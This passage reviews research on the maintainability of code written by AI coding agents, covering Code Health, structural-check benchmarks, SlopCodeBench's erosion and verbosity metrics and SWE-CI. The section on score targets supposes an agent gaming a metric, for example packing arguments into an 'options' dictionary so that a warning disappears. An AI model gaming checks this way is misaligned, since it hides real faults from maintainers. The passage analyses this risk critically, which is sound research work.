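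Publicity for the study has used the phrase "30% defect risk". In the paper, 30% is the reduction in broken refactorings for Qwen, the model with the largest effect. Measured as an increase from healthy to unhealthy code, the risk rose by 17% to 44% in the five medium-sized models, with a median of 31%, so 30% is a reasonable figure for the relative increase in those models. The word "defect" is more misleading, because the failures were broken rewrites of contest programs by models that could not run tests. A team with a test suite would catch many such failures before release. The figure also does not apply to the two set-ups with Sonnet 4.5, which were the strongest in the experiment and are now more than a year old.

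The score is a weak guide to individual files, despite the difference in average risk. Borg and colleagues built a simple predictor for each medium-sized model from Code Health, the number of lines and how unpredictable the code was to the model. Given one refactoring that broke the code and one that did not, such a predictor would identify the broken one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Code Health was the most informative input for every model, but line count had little chance to show an effect because the researchers had deliberately chosen programs of similar length.

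Some of the extra breakage may come from models making more changes to unhealthy code because it has more to fix. Among Sonnet 4.5's refactorings that passed their tests, 82% of those starting from unhealthy code raised the score, compared with 58% of those starting from healthy code. A model that attempts fewer changes will also break fewer programs, whatever the state of the code. Claude Code, which mostly renamed variables and tidied the layout, broke about 5% of programs.

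Refactoring is also an unusual maintenance task because success means that the program behaves exactly as before. The refactoring results therefore do not show whether a model could add a feature more easily to the healthy programs. The benchmarks CodeThread and SWE-Maintain address that question more directly by relating properties of inherited code to how agents perform on later tasks. Borg and colleagues advise companies not to expect quick gains from AI in their worst old code, but they had too few programs below a score of 7 to test this.

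### When the score becomes the target

El Emam and colleagues observe that a design rule needs stronger evidence than a prediction does. A high coupling score can help a team find risky classes even if coupling doesn't cause faults, but limiting coupling will prevent faults only if it does cause them. A related problem, which economists call Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to become unreliable once people aim for it.

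File size explained slightly more of the effort in the four Java systems than all 12 smells together, and a team could respond by splitting its large files. Two of the systems had similar total lengths, but one had 58 files averaging 180 lines and the other had 127 files averaging 89. Maintenance took an adjusted 17 hours on the system with larger files and 28 hours on the one with smaller files. The designs differed in other ways, so the smaller files may not have caused the extra work. Still, a score based on average file length would have ranked these two systems in the wrong order. Sjøberg, Anda and Mockus warn that improving the worst areas of a program can create more problems for the system as a whole.

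Coding agents make this risk more immediate, because they can edit code and recompute a score many times in a few minutes. Borg and colleagues see strong potential in giving agents Code Health as a tool, much as agents already run tests. One smell it detects is a function with too many arguments. Suppose a function in the billing program takes seven: customer, date, currency, tax rate, discount, language and file name. An agent could pack them into a single dictionary called "options". The warning would disappear, but the function would still need all seven values, and a maintainer calling it would have to read its body to find out what the dictionary should contain.

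Borg and colleagues' results also show why a clean-up should not aim only for a higher score. On unhealthy programs, gpt-oss raised the score and passed the tests in 43.5% of cases, compared with 34.1% for Qwen. Ranking the two by that figure would put gpt-oss first, even though it broke 47% of those programs and Qwen broke 28%. The score can also miss real improvements. Much of Claude Code's work was replacing names such as "a" and "n" with descriptive ones. Borg and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers found defects faster when variables had suitable names, but such changes rarely affect Code Health. An agent rewarded only for a higher score would gain almost nothing by making them.

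## Checks for design faults in a single change

A score such as Code Health has to apply to any file, so it doesn't account for what a particular change required. Some researchers instead design a change to test for a specific fault. They give an agent a repository and a request that it can meet either by following the existing design or by taking a quicker approach that leaves the fault in the code. They then test whether the program works and check which approach the agent took.

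Suppose the billing program already has a shared function that formats an invoice, and a customer asks for a monthly statement that shows invoices in the same format. An agent can call the shared function or copy its code into the statement code. The output is identical, so tests of behaviour pass either way, but a short script that searches the statement code for duplicated formatting code would detect the copy.

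### Repositories with a built-in shortcut

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 21 cases of this kind, each a small C++ program with several files. Each case targets one of nine design pressures, such as reusing code instead of copying it, or letting only one part of the program change a piece of state. The agent receives a description of the new behaviour to add, with no hint about design.

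To build a case, the researchers take a common piece of engineering advice and create a situation where an agent can satisfy the request without following that advice. They write functional tests and a structural check, both hidden from the agent. They try the check on intended solutions, typical shortcuts and near misses, and revise it until it separates them reliably.

Each check searches the source code for signs of one shortcut. In one case, the program already has code that parses and validates search filters, and the agent should use it for a new kind of filter. The check flags `std::stoi` and `std::isdigit`, which suggest that the agent has written a second parser, and looks for validation and error handling repeated outside the existing code. A second parser that used a different standard function would not trigger the first rule, though the others might still catch it.

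An evaluation script builds the program with the agent's files, then runs the functional tests and then the structural check. The agent passes only if it satisfies both. No person or model has to judge the result. Zhu and colleagues have published the evaluator so that anyone can run a case with ordinary build commands. Because the checks are public, later models may have seen them in their training data.

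### Four ways to add two numbers

The first case asks for a function that adds two values and has to work for four types of number. The request arrives in three steps, and the early tests cover only integers. An agent can write a separate version of the function for each type:

```cpp
int add(int a, int b) { return a + b; }
double add(double a, double b) { return a + b; }
// ...and two more
```

or a single version that the compiler adapts to every type:

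```cpp
template <typename T>
T add(T a, T b) { return a + b; }
```

The code here is an illustration, not taken from the benchmark. Both versions return the right sums, so both pass the functional tests. The structural check requires a generic definition like the second and reports several type-specific definitions as duplication. Zhu and colleagues write that 17 of the 23 systems they evaluated passed the tests but failed the check, although a table in their paper gives the number as 13.

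Another case is closer to the design problems of a large program. One module passes a packet of data to a second module, which is supposed to validate it. Many systems put some of the validation in the function that passes the packet. The program works, but a maintainer who later changes the validation rules has to look in both modules.

### Results by kind of fault

The 23 systems used models from four families. Eleven ran as agents inside a harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its loop), and the other twelve received the task and returned files directly. Each system had one attempt at each case. Agents passed 45% of cases on average, and the direct models passed 28%. GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both running as agents, passed the most cases, 12 of 21 each. Newer models have since replaced both.

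| Pressure | What a sound change does | Systems passing each case (of 23) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Changes state only in the part that owns it | 23, 4 | 58.7% |
| Change locality | Keeps a change in few places | 5, 10, 18 | 47.8% |
| Side-effect isolation | Keeps logging out of decision logic | 21, 1 | 47.8% |
| Testability | Avoids hidden use of the clock or random numbers | 21, 8, 2 | 44.9% |
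| Extension structure | Adds behaviour without patching central logic | 0, 19 | 41.3% |
| Reuse | Calls existing code instead of copying it | 0, 22, 0 | 31.9% |
| Interfaces | Keeps interfaces narrow | 2, 10 | 26.1% |
| Responsibilities | Leaves each module its own job | 0, 7 | 15.2% |
| Dependency control | Respects the boundaries between modules | 2, 0 | 4.3% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents find architectural pressures hardest, but the ranking is fragile because each pressure has only two or three cases. Almost every system passed one of the three reuse cases, and none passed the other two. With one different case, reuse could have ranked near the top of the table or at the bottom.

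The pass rates also mix design faults with ordinary failures. Of the 483 attempts, 175 passed. Another 152 failed only the functional tests, 50 failed both the tests and the structural check, and 42 did not compile. Both dependency-control cases appear in the paper as examples of refactorings that agents began correctly but did not carry through the repository, which left code that failed to build or failed every check. The agents could read files but could not compile or run anything, so they probably missed some errors that they would have caught in normal use. The 4.3% is therefore weak evidence that agents disregard module boundaries.

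In the remaining 64 attempts, the program worked and only the structural check failed, which is the kind of failure the method was designed to find. These are 27% of the attempts that passed the functional tests. The paper's case-by-case table adds up to only 32 such attempts, which would lower the share to about 15%. On either count, a benchmark that used only functional tests would have accepted a substantial number of changes containing the fault that the case was built to detect.

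### Design rules from code reviews

*Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes its design rules from the projects themselves, whereas in *Needle in the Repo* the researchers decide what good design is. Its benchmark, SWE-Shield, adds design constraints to 495 tasks from six projects, drawn from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

A language model reads the comments from past code reviews six at a time and extracts each design suggestion. It then compares the code before and after the review to see whether the contributor adopted the suggestion. Suggestions about the same problem become one constraint, which states the problem, the acceptable solutions and the conditions under which each applies. The researchers attached a constraint to a task if it came from the review of the original fix or closely matched what that fix did. Human annotators checked 2,458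 of these constraint-task pairs and kept 1,787.

Three language models then label each constraint as satisfied, violated or not applicable for each patch. A verdict of satisfied or violated needs two votes. In a sample of 318 patches, the verdicts matched those of human experts 80.8% of the time.

On the tasks from Verified, three agents passed the tests 70% to 77% of the time, but only 33% to 43% of their patches satisfied every applicable constraint. On the harder tasks from Pro, one agent ran with four models. Its pass rate ranged from 13% to 43%, and its full compliance rate from 39% to 50%. Among patches that passed the tests, 35% to 53% complied fully, depending on the agent. Some of the others violated no constraint because none applied to them. Across all patches, 36% to 43% violated at least one constraint.

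Yu and colleagues also checked whether patches that pass the tests are more likely to comply, and found almost no association. On a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one, the highest value for any agent was 0.12. Noise would push this figure towards zero, because the judges disagree with experts in about a fifth of cases, many of the Pro tasks are broken, and the calculation groups patches to which no constraint applied with those that violated one. The true association may be somewhat stronger, but it would have to be much stronger before a pass rate could be used to estimate compliance.

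Many of the violations are not about maintainability. One constraint from the web framework Django requires a file-locking function to catch only the error that means another process holds the lock. An agent's patch caught every operating-system error, so an unrelated fault could look like a busy lock. In another Django task, developers had once removed duplicate database results with a method called `distinct()`, then reverted the fix because it failed on PostgreSQL. Nearly ten years later they settled on a different approach. An agent using Gemini 3 Pro wrote the `distinct()` version and passed all the tests. Both patches contain broken behaviour that the tests don't cover, which is a different problem from working code that is hard to change.

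Agents violate some constraints because they lack information about them. When the researchers supplied the relevant constraints and asked for a revised patch, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches with a violation fell from 37% to 31%. The pass rate also fell for every model except GPT-5. Some of the developers' own merged patches also break the constraints, so a violation does not show that the project would have rejected the change.

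### Replacing the judge with a program

A program gives the same verdict every time, but a panel of models may not. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turns review comments into 303 repair tasks, each with one test for the repair and another for the reviewer's extra requirement. Each task has two reference patches, one that passes only the repair test and one that passes both, which show that the requirement is separate from the repair and that a patch can meet both. Four models produced 644 repairs that passed the first test, but 221 of these failed the second, even though the agents had been told the requirement.

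The disadvantage of tests is that they can only check what a program does. About half of the tasks in SWE-Gate concern how the program reports errors, such as requiring an error message to name the unsupported data type. He et al. filtered out naming, formatting and anything else they could not verify, so most of what remains concerns additional behaviour rather than structure.

Programs can check some structural rules without running the code. *ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool that turns written instructions for agents into checks. The tool builds a graph of module dependencies, which it can use to detect forbidden dependencies, cycles and crossed boundaries. A language model still checks broader design principles.

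Rules that are easy to check may have little to do with how hard code is to change later. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned 823 written policies from 12 projects into checks and found that agents violated 43.1% of those that applied. Most of the policies concern documentation, style and tests, and following them saves reviewers trouble. But one limits the summary line of a commit to 71 characters, and breaking it does not make the code harder to modify.

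### The next change that a check assumes

A structural check identifies a specific fault for a developer to fix, which a general score often does not. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) scores agents' improvements to existing code with 92 general rules, such as a maximum nesting depth of three. A low score shows that code departs from common practice, whereas the failed check in the addition case shows that the agent wrote the same logic several times.

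As with the two exporters, whether that matters depends on the next request. The generic function is easier to change if a customer wants every addition logged. If the customer wants a warning when an integer becomes too large to store, the separate versions may be easier to change, because the maintainer can edit only the integer ones. The check rates the generic function as better in both cases. Constraints from code reviews are also predictions about future work, though they rest on more experience, since reviewers know how their project tends to change.

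A check can also reject a sound design that its author did not foresee. One case in *Needle in the Repo* asks the agent to give a sorting stage access to only the data it needs. The check looks for a new "view" type that follows the repository's pattern. A sorting stage that received a plain list of sort keys might be just as well isolated, but it would not contain that type. Zhu and colleagues tested their checks against variant solutions, but only those they had thought of. All 23 systems failed five of the 21 cases, and the pass rates alone cannot show how much of this is because the tasks were hard or the checks were too narrow.

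Comparing an agent's code with a reference solution can still miss suitable reuse. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) list the existing functions that a reference solution calls and count how many of them the agent's code also calls. An agent that uses a different but equally suitable function gets no credit. They therefore check separately for signs of copying by looking for new code that bypasses an existing function but calls at least 80% of the functions that the bypassed function relies on.

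None of these checks measures how much extra work a fault causes later. Ten cases in *Needle in the Repo* end after one change, so the extra effort for a later maintainer is inferred from the design. The other eleven cases have further steps, and their pass rate is 20.6%, compared with 53.5% for the single-step cases. Bad early design could explain the drop, but so could having more chances to fail. If every step had to succeed and each had a 53.5% chance, about 29% of attempts would pass two steps and 15% would pass three. To measure how much work the four separate addition functions add, a researcher would need to have agents attempt the same follow-on task from each version of the code.

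## SlopCodeBench: agents extending programs they wrote themselves

In SlopCodeBench, an agent writes a program from scratch and then extends it several times, without knowing in advance what the extensions will be. This is one way to observe how a design hinders later changes. The name comes from "slop", slang for the bulky, low-quality code that models can produce.

Orlanski and colleagues wrote the benchmark's 36 problems by hand, dropping drafts that a leading agent could solve in one attempt or that did not really test design decisions. Each problem has three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total, and the agent receives new requirements at each one.

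### A code searcher in five stages

One problem, `code_search`, asks for a command-line program that searches a folder of source code and prints every match.

| Checkpoint | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or text patterns |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files as well |
| 3 | Match code by its structure, with placeholders such as `$X` for any single element |
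| 4 | Add selector rules and fix matches automatically |
| 5 | Support Go, Rust and Java |

The agent writes its first version at checkpoint 1 without any information about the later requirements. If it scatters Python-specific logic through that version, it has to rework that logic at checkpoint 2 and again at checkpoint 5. If it keeps everything about a language in one place, adding another language takes much less work. Checkpoint 3 requires a different kind of change, because searching the text is no longer enough and the program has to parse the code.

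The specification covers only what the program accepts and prints: the command's arguments, the format of the rules file and the fields in each line of output. The agent decides which files, classes and functions to create. The hidden tests run the finished program from outside, so a sound solution cannot fail because of the name of a helper function, as it could with the pylint test in SWE-bench Verified. The specification gives some examples, but the agent has to work out the edge cases itself.

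After each checkpoint, the evaluators keep the agent's working folder but discard the conversation, so at the next checkpoint the agent has to learn how the program works by reading the code, much as a new maintainer would. However, the same model writes and maintains the code, and a design that suits one model may not suit another model or a person.

### Strict, isolated and core success

Each checkpoint has core tests, for behaviour that the specification states or shows, and further tests for error handling and less obvious cases. The tests from all earlier checkpoints run again too. Orlanski and colleagues report three success rates:

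- **Strict:** every test passes, including those from earlier checkpoints.
- **Isolated:** every test written for the current checkpoint passes.
- **Core:** the core tests for the current checkpoint pass.

If an agent's code searcher reports the wrong column number for some matches at checkpoint 1 and the agent never fixes the mistake, that one bug prevents all five checkpoints from succeeding strictly. The isolated rate limits this effect, although a new test may still fail because of the old bug.

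### Erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also compute two static metrics after every checkpoint, without showing the agent the results. Erosion measures how far a program's complexity has collected in a few complicated functions, which tends to happen when an agent keeps patching new cases into existing code. Every function first gets a mass:

mass = CC × √SLOC

Here CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is its number of source lines. Because of the square root, a function with four times as many lines has only twice the mass. Then

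erosion = mass of the functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

For example, suppose a program has three functions. The first has 16 lines and a complexity of 3, so its mass is 12. The second has 25 lines and a complexity of 5, so its mass is 25. The third has 100 lines and a complexity of 12, so its mass is 120. Only the third is above the complexity cutoff, so erosion is 120 ÷ 157, or 0.76. If the agent splits that function into two, with complexities of 6 and 7, erosion falls to 0.

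As with the Maintainability Index, splitting a function lowers the score whether the split separates two jobs or cuts through the middle of one. The cutoff also makes the score jump when a function crosses it. If the large function had a complexity of 10, erosion would be 0, and one more if-statement would raise erosion to 110 ÷ 147, or 0.75. In a program with hundreds of functions, the same if-statement would barely change the score, but many of these programs start small.

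The cutoff matches McCabe's limit of 10 but lacks his exception for long lists of independent cases. Command-line programs often have such a list in the function that picks an action for each command.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are redundant or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that a pattern flags or that duplicate other code ÷ all lines

The paper uses 137 patterns based on common advice, complaints from social media and wasteful code that Orlanski and colleagues had observed. One published pattern flags `a < b and b < c`, which Python programmers can shorten to `a < b < c`. A maintainer would hardly notice the difference, so the duplicated lines are the more serious part of the score.

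Different measures of structure can also disagree about the same code. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement. Prompting perturbs one architecture, an AI reviewer both* (2026) compares how two program architectures hold up when agents change them, and its erosion estimates point in the opposite direction from its main structural result.

### How the agents did

The paper tests 15 models, all writing Python and most running in their own developer's harness. No model passed every test at every checkpoint of even one problem. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, publishes an online leaderboard, *SlopCode Bench*, that includes newer models. The first five rows of the table are from the paper and the last four are from the leaderboard.

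| Model | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 60.7% | $0.66 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.7% | 18.9% | 51.0% | $0.74 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 67.3% | $3.17 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 2.0% | 4.1% | 28.1% | $0.34 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
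| GPT 6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | $3.84 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Opus 5.5 (medium effort) | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | $7.91 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Newer models have raised the best strict rate only from 29 of 196 checkpoints to 32, partly because strict scoring is all-or-nothing. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) graded 35 of the 36 problems by the share of hidden tests that pass at the final checkpoint, and describes pass rates on that scale as close to saturation. Many unsolved checkpoints therefore probably fail only a few tests.

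Comparing verbosity between the old and new runs is risky because the leaderboard describes 205 distinct patterns, not 137. It also lists 83% of GPT 6 Astra's lines as flagged, which is incompatible with a verbosity of 0.16.

GPT 5.5 succeeded in isolation at 55 checkpoints but strictly at only 29. At the other 26, the new behaviour worked but something from an earlier checkpoint did not. The success rates don't show whether these failures were inherited or new regressions. In SWE-Maintain, Pan and colleagues found that agents' earlier changes harmed later tasks mainly through inherited test failures. They also found that agent code that kept earlier tests passing was as good a starting point as developers' code.

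From the first checkpoint to the last, the average cost per checkpoint rose 2.2 times, and the core success rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Erosion increased in 77% of runs through a problem, and verbosity increased in 75.5%. The average number of functions per program with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplication, which rose by 96%, while the density of flagged patterns rose by only 0.3%.

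Opus 4.7's `forge`, a command-line tool for managing computing resources, shows what a high score can look like. At the first checkpoint, its `main()` function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used a standard library to handle the command's options. Eight checkpoints in, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, and its mass had risen from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had replaced the library with a hand-written loop containing two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. Adding an eighth option the same way would require two more branches, and changing how options work would require edits in fourteen places.

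The rise in costs and fall in success may not be due to code like this, because later requirements may be harder and a longer program takes more reading even when it is well organised. To separate these explanations, a researcher would have to start an agent on the last checkpoint of `forge` from a well-organised program. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately avoid replacing the agent's code between checkpoints, because that would break the link between the agent's early decisions and their consequences. Paired designs such as CodeThread do replace the code.

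### Comparison with human repositories

To find out whether these scores are unusual, Orlanski and colleagues computed them for 473 maintained Python repositories on GitHub, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 commits from each repository's history, 13,667 in all. The averages for human repositories come from each repository's most recent commit.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
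|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Histories in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Erosion added per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |

Only 18 of the 473 repositories are more verbose than the average agent program. Popular projects do no better than obscure ones, with an average erosion of 0.37 for repositories with at least 10,000 stars and 0.33 for those with fewer than 100. The large gap between agents and repositories therefore doesn't come just from comparing agents with the most polished software on GitHub.

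However, the two groups contain very different programs. Agents wrote small, single-purpose tools in one sitting, while the human repositories include scientific libraries and web frameworks whose maintainers have had years to reorganise them. One long list of commands can account for most of a small tool's erosion score but hardly affects the score of a library with thousands of functions. The verbosity patterns also favour the human code, because Orlanski and colleagues wrote them with agents' habits in mind. People's first versions of similar tools would be a closer match, and people's solutions to the same 36 problems would be better still.

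The growth rates are harder to interpret than the levels because agents and repositories have different kinds of steps. An agent's step is a new set of requirements, which can add a large part of the program at once, while a repository's step is the gap between two sampled commits, which may contain one small fix or several months of work. An agent that adds more code per step will also tend to change its scores more.

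Growth in erosion also explains only a small part of the gap between agents and people, most of which is present before an agent has extended anything. An average problem has between five and six checkpoints, so at 0.0264 per step, erosion rises by roughly 0.12 from start to finish. Since the average across all checkpoints is 0.68, agents' first versions must score around 0.6, already far above the human average.

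Orlanski and colleagues also compared commits from before and after January 2024 in 321 repositories. The typical repository's erosion was 0.014 higher in the later period, which they consider consistent with a small decline in quality as developers began to use agents. But erosion in human-written code usually rises by 0.0053 per step, so ordinary drift would produce the same increase in about three steps.

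High scores also don't always indicate neglect. The machine-learning library transformers has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. Maintainers have more places to update when something common to all the models changes, but they can alter one model without affecting the rest. The scientific library scikit-learn has little redundant code, with a verbosity of 0.09, yet its erosion of 0.41 is above the human average.

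### Prompts that ask for better code

Orlanski and colleagues then tested whether agents would write better code if asked. The standard prompt contains only instructions to solve the specification fully and keep track of the packages used. An "anti-slop" prompt adds a list of things to avoid, including functions that do too much, heavy nesting, long if-else chains and variables used only once. A "plan-first" prompt contains a similar list and instructions to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy it up.

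| Model and prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Strict successes (of 196) | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex, standard | 0.64 | 0.46 | 22 | $0.66 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 22 | $0.73 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex, plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 16 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4, standard | 0.51 | 0.33 | 21 | $0.72 |
| GPT 5.4, anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 18 | $0.90 |
| GPT 5.4, plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 19 | $0.83 |
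| GPT 5.5, standard | 0.49 | 0.32 | 29 | $1.51 |
| GPT 5.5, anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 18 | $1.68 |
| GPT 5.5, plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 16 | $1.61 |

Both prompts lowered erosion and verbosity for all three models. The agents' scores started out better but then mostly worsened at about the usual rate. The exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, which ended with better scores than it started with. Some of the initial gain is unsurprising, because the prompt warns against several things the two metrics count.

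Strict success fell in five of the six comparisons and stayed level in the sixth. Most of the drops are small enough to be chance, especially since one early bug can cause failures at several checkpoints. GPT 5.5's losses of 11 and 13 checkpoints out of 29 are harder to attribute to chance. Both prompts tell agents to avoid unusual defensive checks, which may have led them to leave out error handling that the hidden tests cover. The plan-first prompt slightly raised the core success rate for all three models, so any drop in strict success under that prompt came from the more demanding tests or the older ones.

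The leaderboard lists some of these runs without naming the prompt. Its lowest erosion score, 0.280 for GPT 5.4, matches the run with the anti-slop prompt, so it is not a reliable measure of how that model normally behaves.

### Does erosion make later changes fail?

The appendix to Orlanski and colleagues' paper reports how strongly several measures of the code at one checkpoint correlate with the pass rate and cost at the next checkpoint.

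| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Flagged patterns per line | −0.052 | 0.151 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion is almost uncorrelated with whether the next checkpoint succeeds, and only weakly correlated with its cost. Orlanski and colleagues also tried eight variants of the measure with different cutoffs or weights for length. The strongest correlation with pass rate among them was −0.136, still weaker than that of a simple line count. Size was also the better predictor in the four Java systems that Sjøberg and colleagues studied. Even the correlations for length are hard to interpret, because programs get longer as their requirements get harder.

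Runs of the same model at different effort settings don't suggest a strong link either. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 5.5's erosion fell from 0.70 at medium effort to 0.50 at the highest setting listed, but its strict successes also fell, from 28 to 25. GPT 6 Sol's erosion fell slightly with more effort, and it lost four strict successes. GPT 6 Astra's erosion fell from 0.70 to 0.56, and it gained three strict successes.

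These correlations cannot settle the question, because agents that write tidier code may differ in other ways. Chapados and colleagues changed erosion experimentally. After every turn in which an agent edited code, their software listed the edited functions with a complexity above 6 and prompted the agent to simplify them. A second report listed changed lines that the agent's own tests did not run. A control group received only a general reminder, at the same points, to keep the code readable and well tested.

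The feedback kept average erosion at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint, whether agents received the complexity report alone or both reports. Giving agents measurements while they work can therefore prevent the steady increase that Orlanski and colleagues' prompts mostly failed to stop. Much of the improvement came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them, only 8% to 18% of the difference in erosion remained for three of the four models. But the splits were not necessarily arbitrary. In a manual review of 20 of the largest reductions, drawn from two of the models, 17 came from dividing the code into sensible, named parts that could be tested separately. The total number of branches also fell by 14% to 21% in those three models.

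If erosion caused many of the later failures, removing nearly all of it should have helped agents pass more tests at the last checkpoint. The table compares agents that received both reports with agents that received only the reminder.

| Model | Erosion with reminder only | Change in share of hidden tests passed with both reports (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −2.4 points (−6.1 to +1.2) |
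| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | 0.0 points (−3.1 to +3.2) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −5.8 points (−15.9 to +4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −2.8 points (−6.3 to +0.8) |

No model improved. The combined estimate is a loss of 1.7 points, with an interval that just includes zero, and a different analysis of the same runs suggests a small but real loss. Haiku's results provide little evidence about erosion, because the reminder alone had already removed most of it. The other three models' results make it unlikely that erosion caused a large share of the failures in these programs.

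A smaller or slower effect remains possible. The agents had a fixed number of tokens for each checkpoint, so the tokens spent on tidying may have cancelled out a benefit from better structure. Chapados and colleagues also think the programs are too small, and the sequences too short, for good structure to help. They expect the benefit to appear in codebases with millions of lines, but nobody has tested this yet.

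Any benefit might also appear as less effort rather than more successes. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of repositories that behave the same but differ in how many SonarQube rules they break. In three pairs, agents had made a clean repository worse by merging helper functions into their callers, duplicating logic and adding dead code. These faults are close to the ones that erosion and verbosity measure. In the other three pairs, agents had cleaned up a messy repository. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times in the cleaner version and ten times in the messier one, for 660 attempts in total.

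The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code, so cleanliness made no real difference to success. On the cleaner code it read 7% fewer tokens and returned to files it had already edited 34% less often. The token saving is uncertain. Across ten attempts at a task, the highest token count was typically 2.5 times the lowest, and of the 27 tasks designed to be sensitive to cleanliness, 16 took fewer tokens on the cleaner code and 11 took fewer on the messier code. Both researchers work for the company that makes SonarQube, though a finding of no effect on success hardly serves its interests.

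Thirteen of the tasks required going through a single very complex method or class, which is what erosion is designed to detect. On these tasks, the agent read an average of 1.8% more tokens in the cleaner version, but the results varied widely with how the clean-up had divided the code. In the Java library commons-bcel, the clean-up had replaced two methods of several hundred lines each with short ones that each call about ten named helpers. Agents could search for the helper they needed, and one task took 35% fewer input tokens. In the job-management system genie, the clean-up had extracted helpers around the main logic but left that logic unchanged, and one task took 8% more input tokens.

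## SWE-CI: scoring an agent on a codebase's way to a later version

Like SlopCodeBench, SWE-CI has agents build on their own earlier changes, but it uses real Python repositories with years of history instead of fairly small programs written from scratch. Chen and colleagues give an agent an old version of a project and measure how close it can bring the code, in up to 20 rounds, to the version its developers reached months later. "CI" stands for continuous integration, the practice of merging small changes often and running automated tests after each one.

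### Choosing the two versions

Chen and colleagues found 4,923 Python projects on GitHub with at least three years of active maintenance, more than 500 stars, unit tests and a licence that allows reuse. They searched each project's history for stretches during which its external dependencies stayed the same, so that one software environment could run the code from both ends. The first commit in a stretch is the base, and the last is the target.

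Chen and colleagues dropped pairs with fewer than 1,000 changed lines, pairs whose tests would not run, and pairs in which the target did not pass at least five more tests than the base. Of the 137 that remained, they chose the 100 with the longest histories for the benchmark. These come from 68 repositories, and the base and target are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart. They clarify on the dataset's web page that the 233 days refer to the developers' history, not to how long an agent works.

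Keeping the packages constant makes the runs repeatable but leaves out a common kind of maintenance, adapting code to new versions of the packages it uses.

### One round of the loop

Each round begins by running the target's tests on the current code. One agent, the "architect", receives full reports on the tests that should pass but don't. It reads those tests and the source code, traces the failures to their causes and writes a document with one to five requirements. Each requirement names a file and a class or function, describes the problem, and specifies the expected behaviour and how to verify it. The architect is prompted to favour changes that will make the most tests pass, and to repair shared low-level modules before special cases. It is not allowed to write the code itself.

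A second agent, the "programmer", reads the document and edits the source files. Its instructions are to make only the changes that the requirements need, so it should not reorganise an unwieldy file along the way. Neither agent may run the tests or change them. The evaluation software then runs the tests again, and the next round starts from the code the programmer left. The same model plays both roles unless Chen and colleagues specify otherwise, so a low score can come from badly chosen requirements as well as from bad code.

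Suppose the target version of the billing program can issue credit notes, and 50 of its tests fail on the old code, 30 of them because they import a module that does not exist yet. The architect would probably ask for that module in the first round and leave details such as how a credit note changes the tax total for later.

Both agents can read the tests, so an agent is less likely to fail because it couldn't guess a function name, as could happen in SWE-bench Verified. But it can also learn in the first round everything the code will have to do in the last. An agent working on SlopCodeBench has to choose a design without that knowledge, as developers usually do.

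### From test counts to EvoScore

After each round, Chen and colleagues calculate what they call the normalized change. Let n(c) be the number of the target's tests that codebase c passes, with c₀ for the base and c* for the target. Then

a(c) = [n(c) − n(c₀)] ÷ [n(c*) − n(c₀)], if n(c) is at least n(c₀)

a(c) = [n(c) − n(c₀)] ÷ n(c₀), otherwise

If the old billing program passes 100 tests and the target passes 150, an agent whose code passes 130 has closed 30 of the 50-test gap and scores 0.6. An agent whose code passes only 80 scores −0.2. The scale runs from −1, when every test that passed at the start now fails, to 1, when the agent has closed the whole gap.

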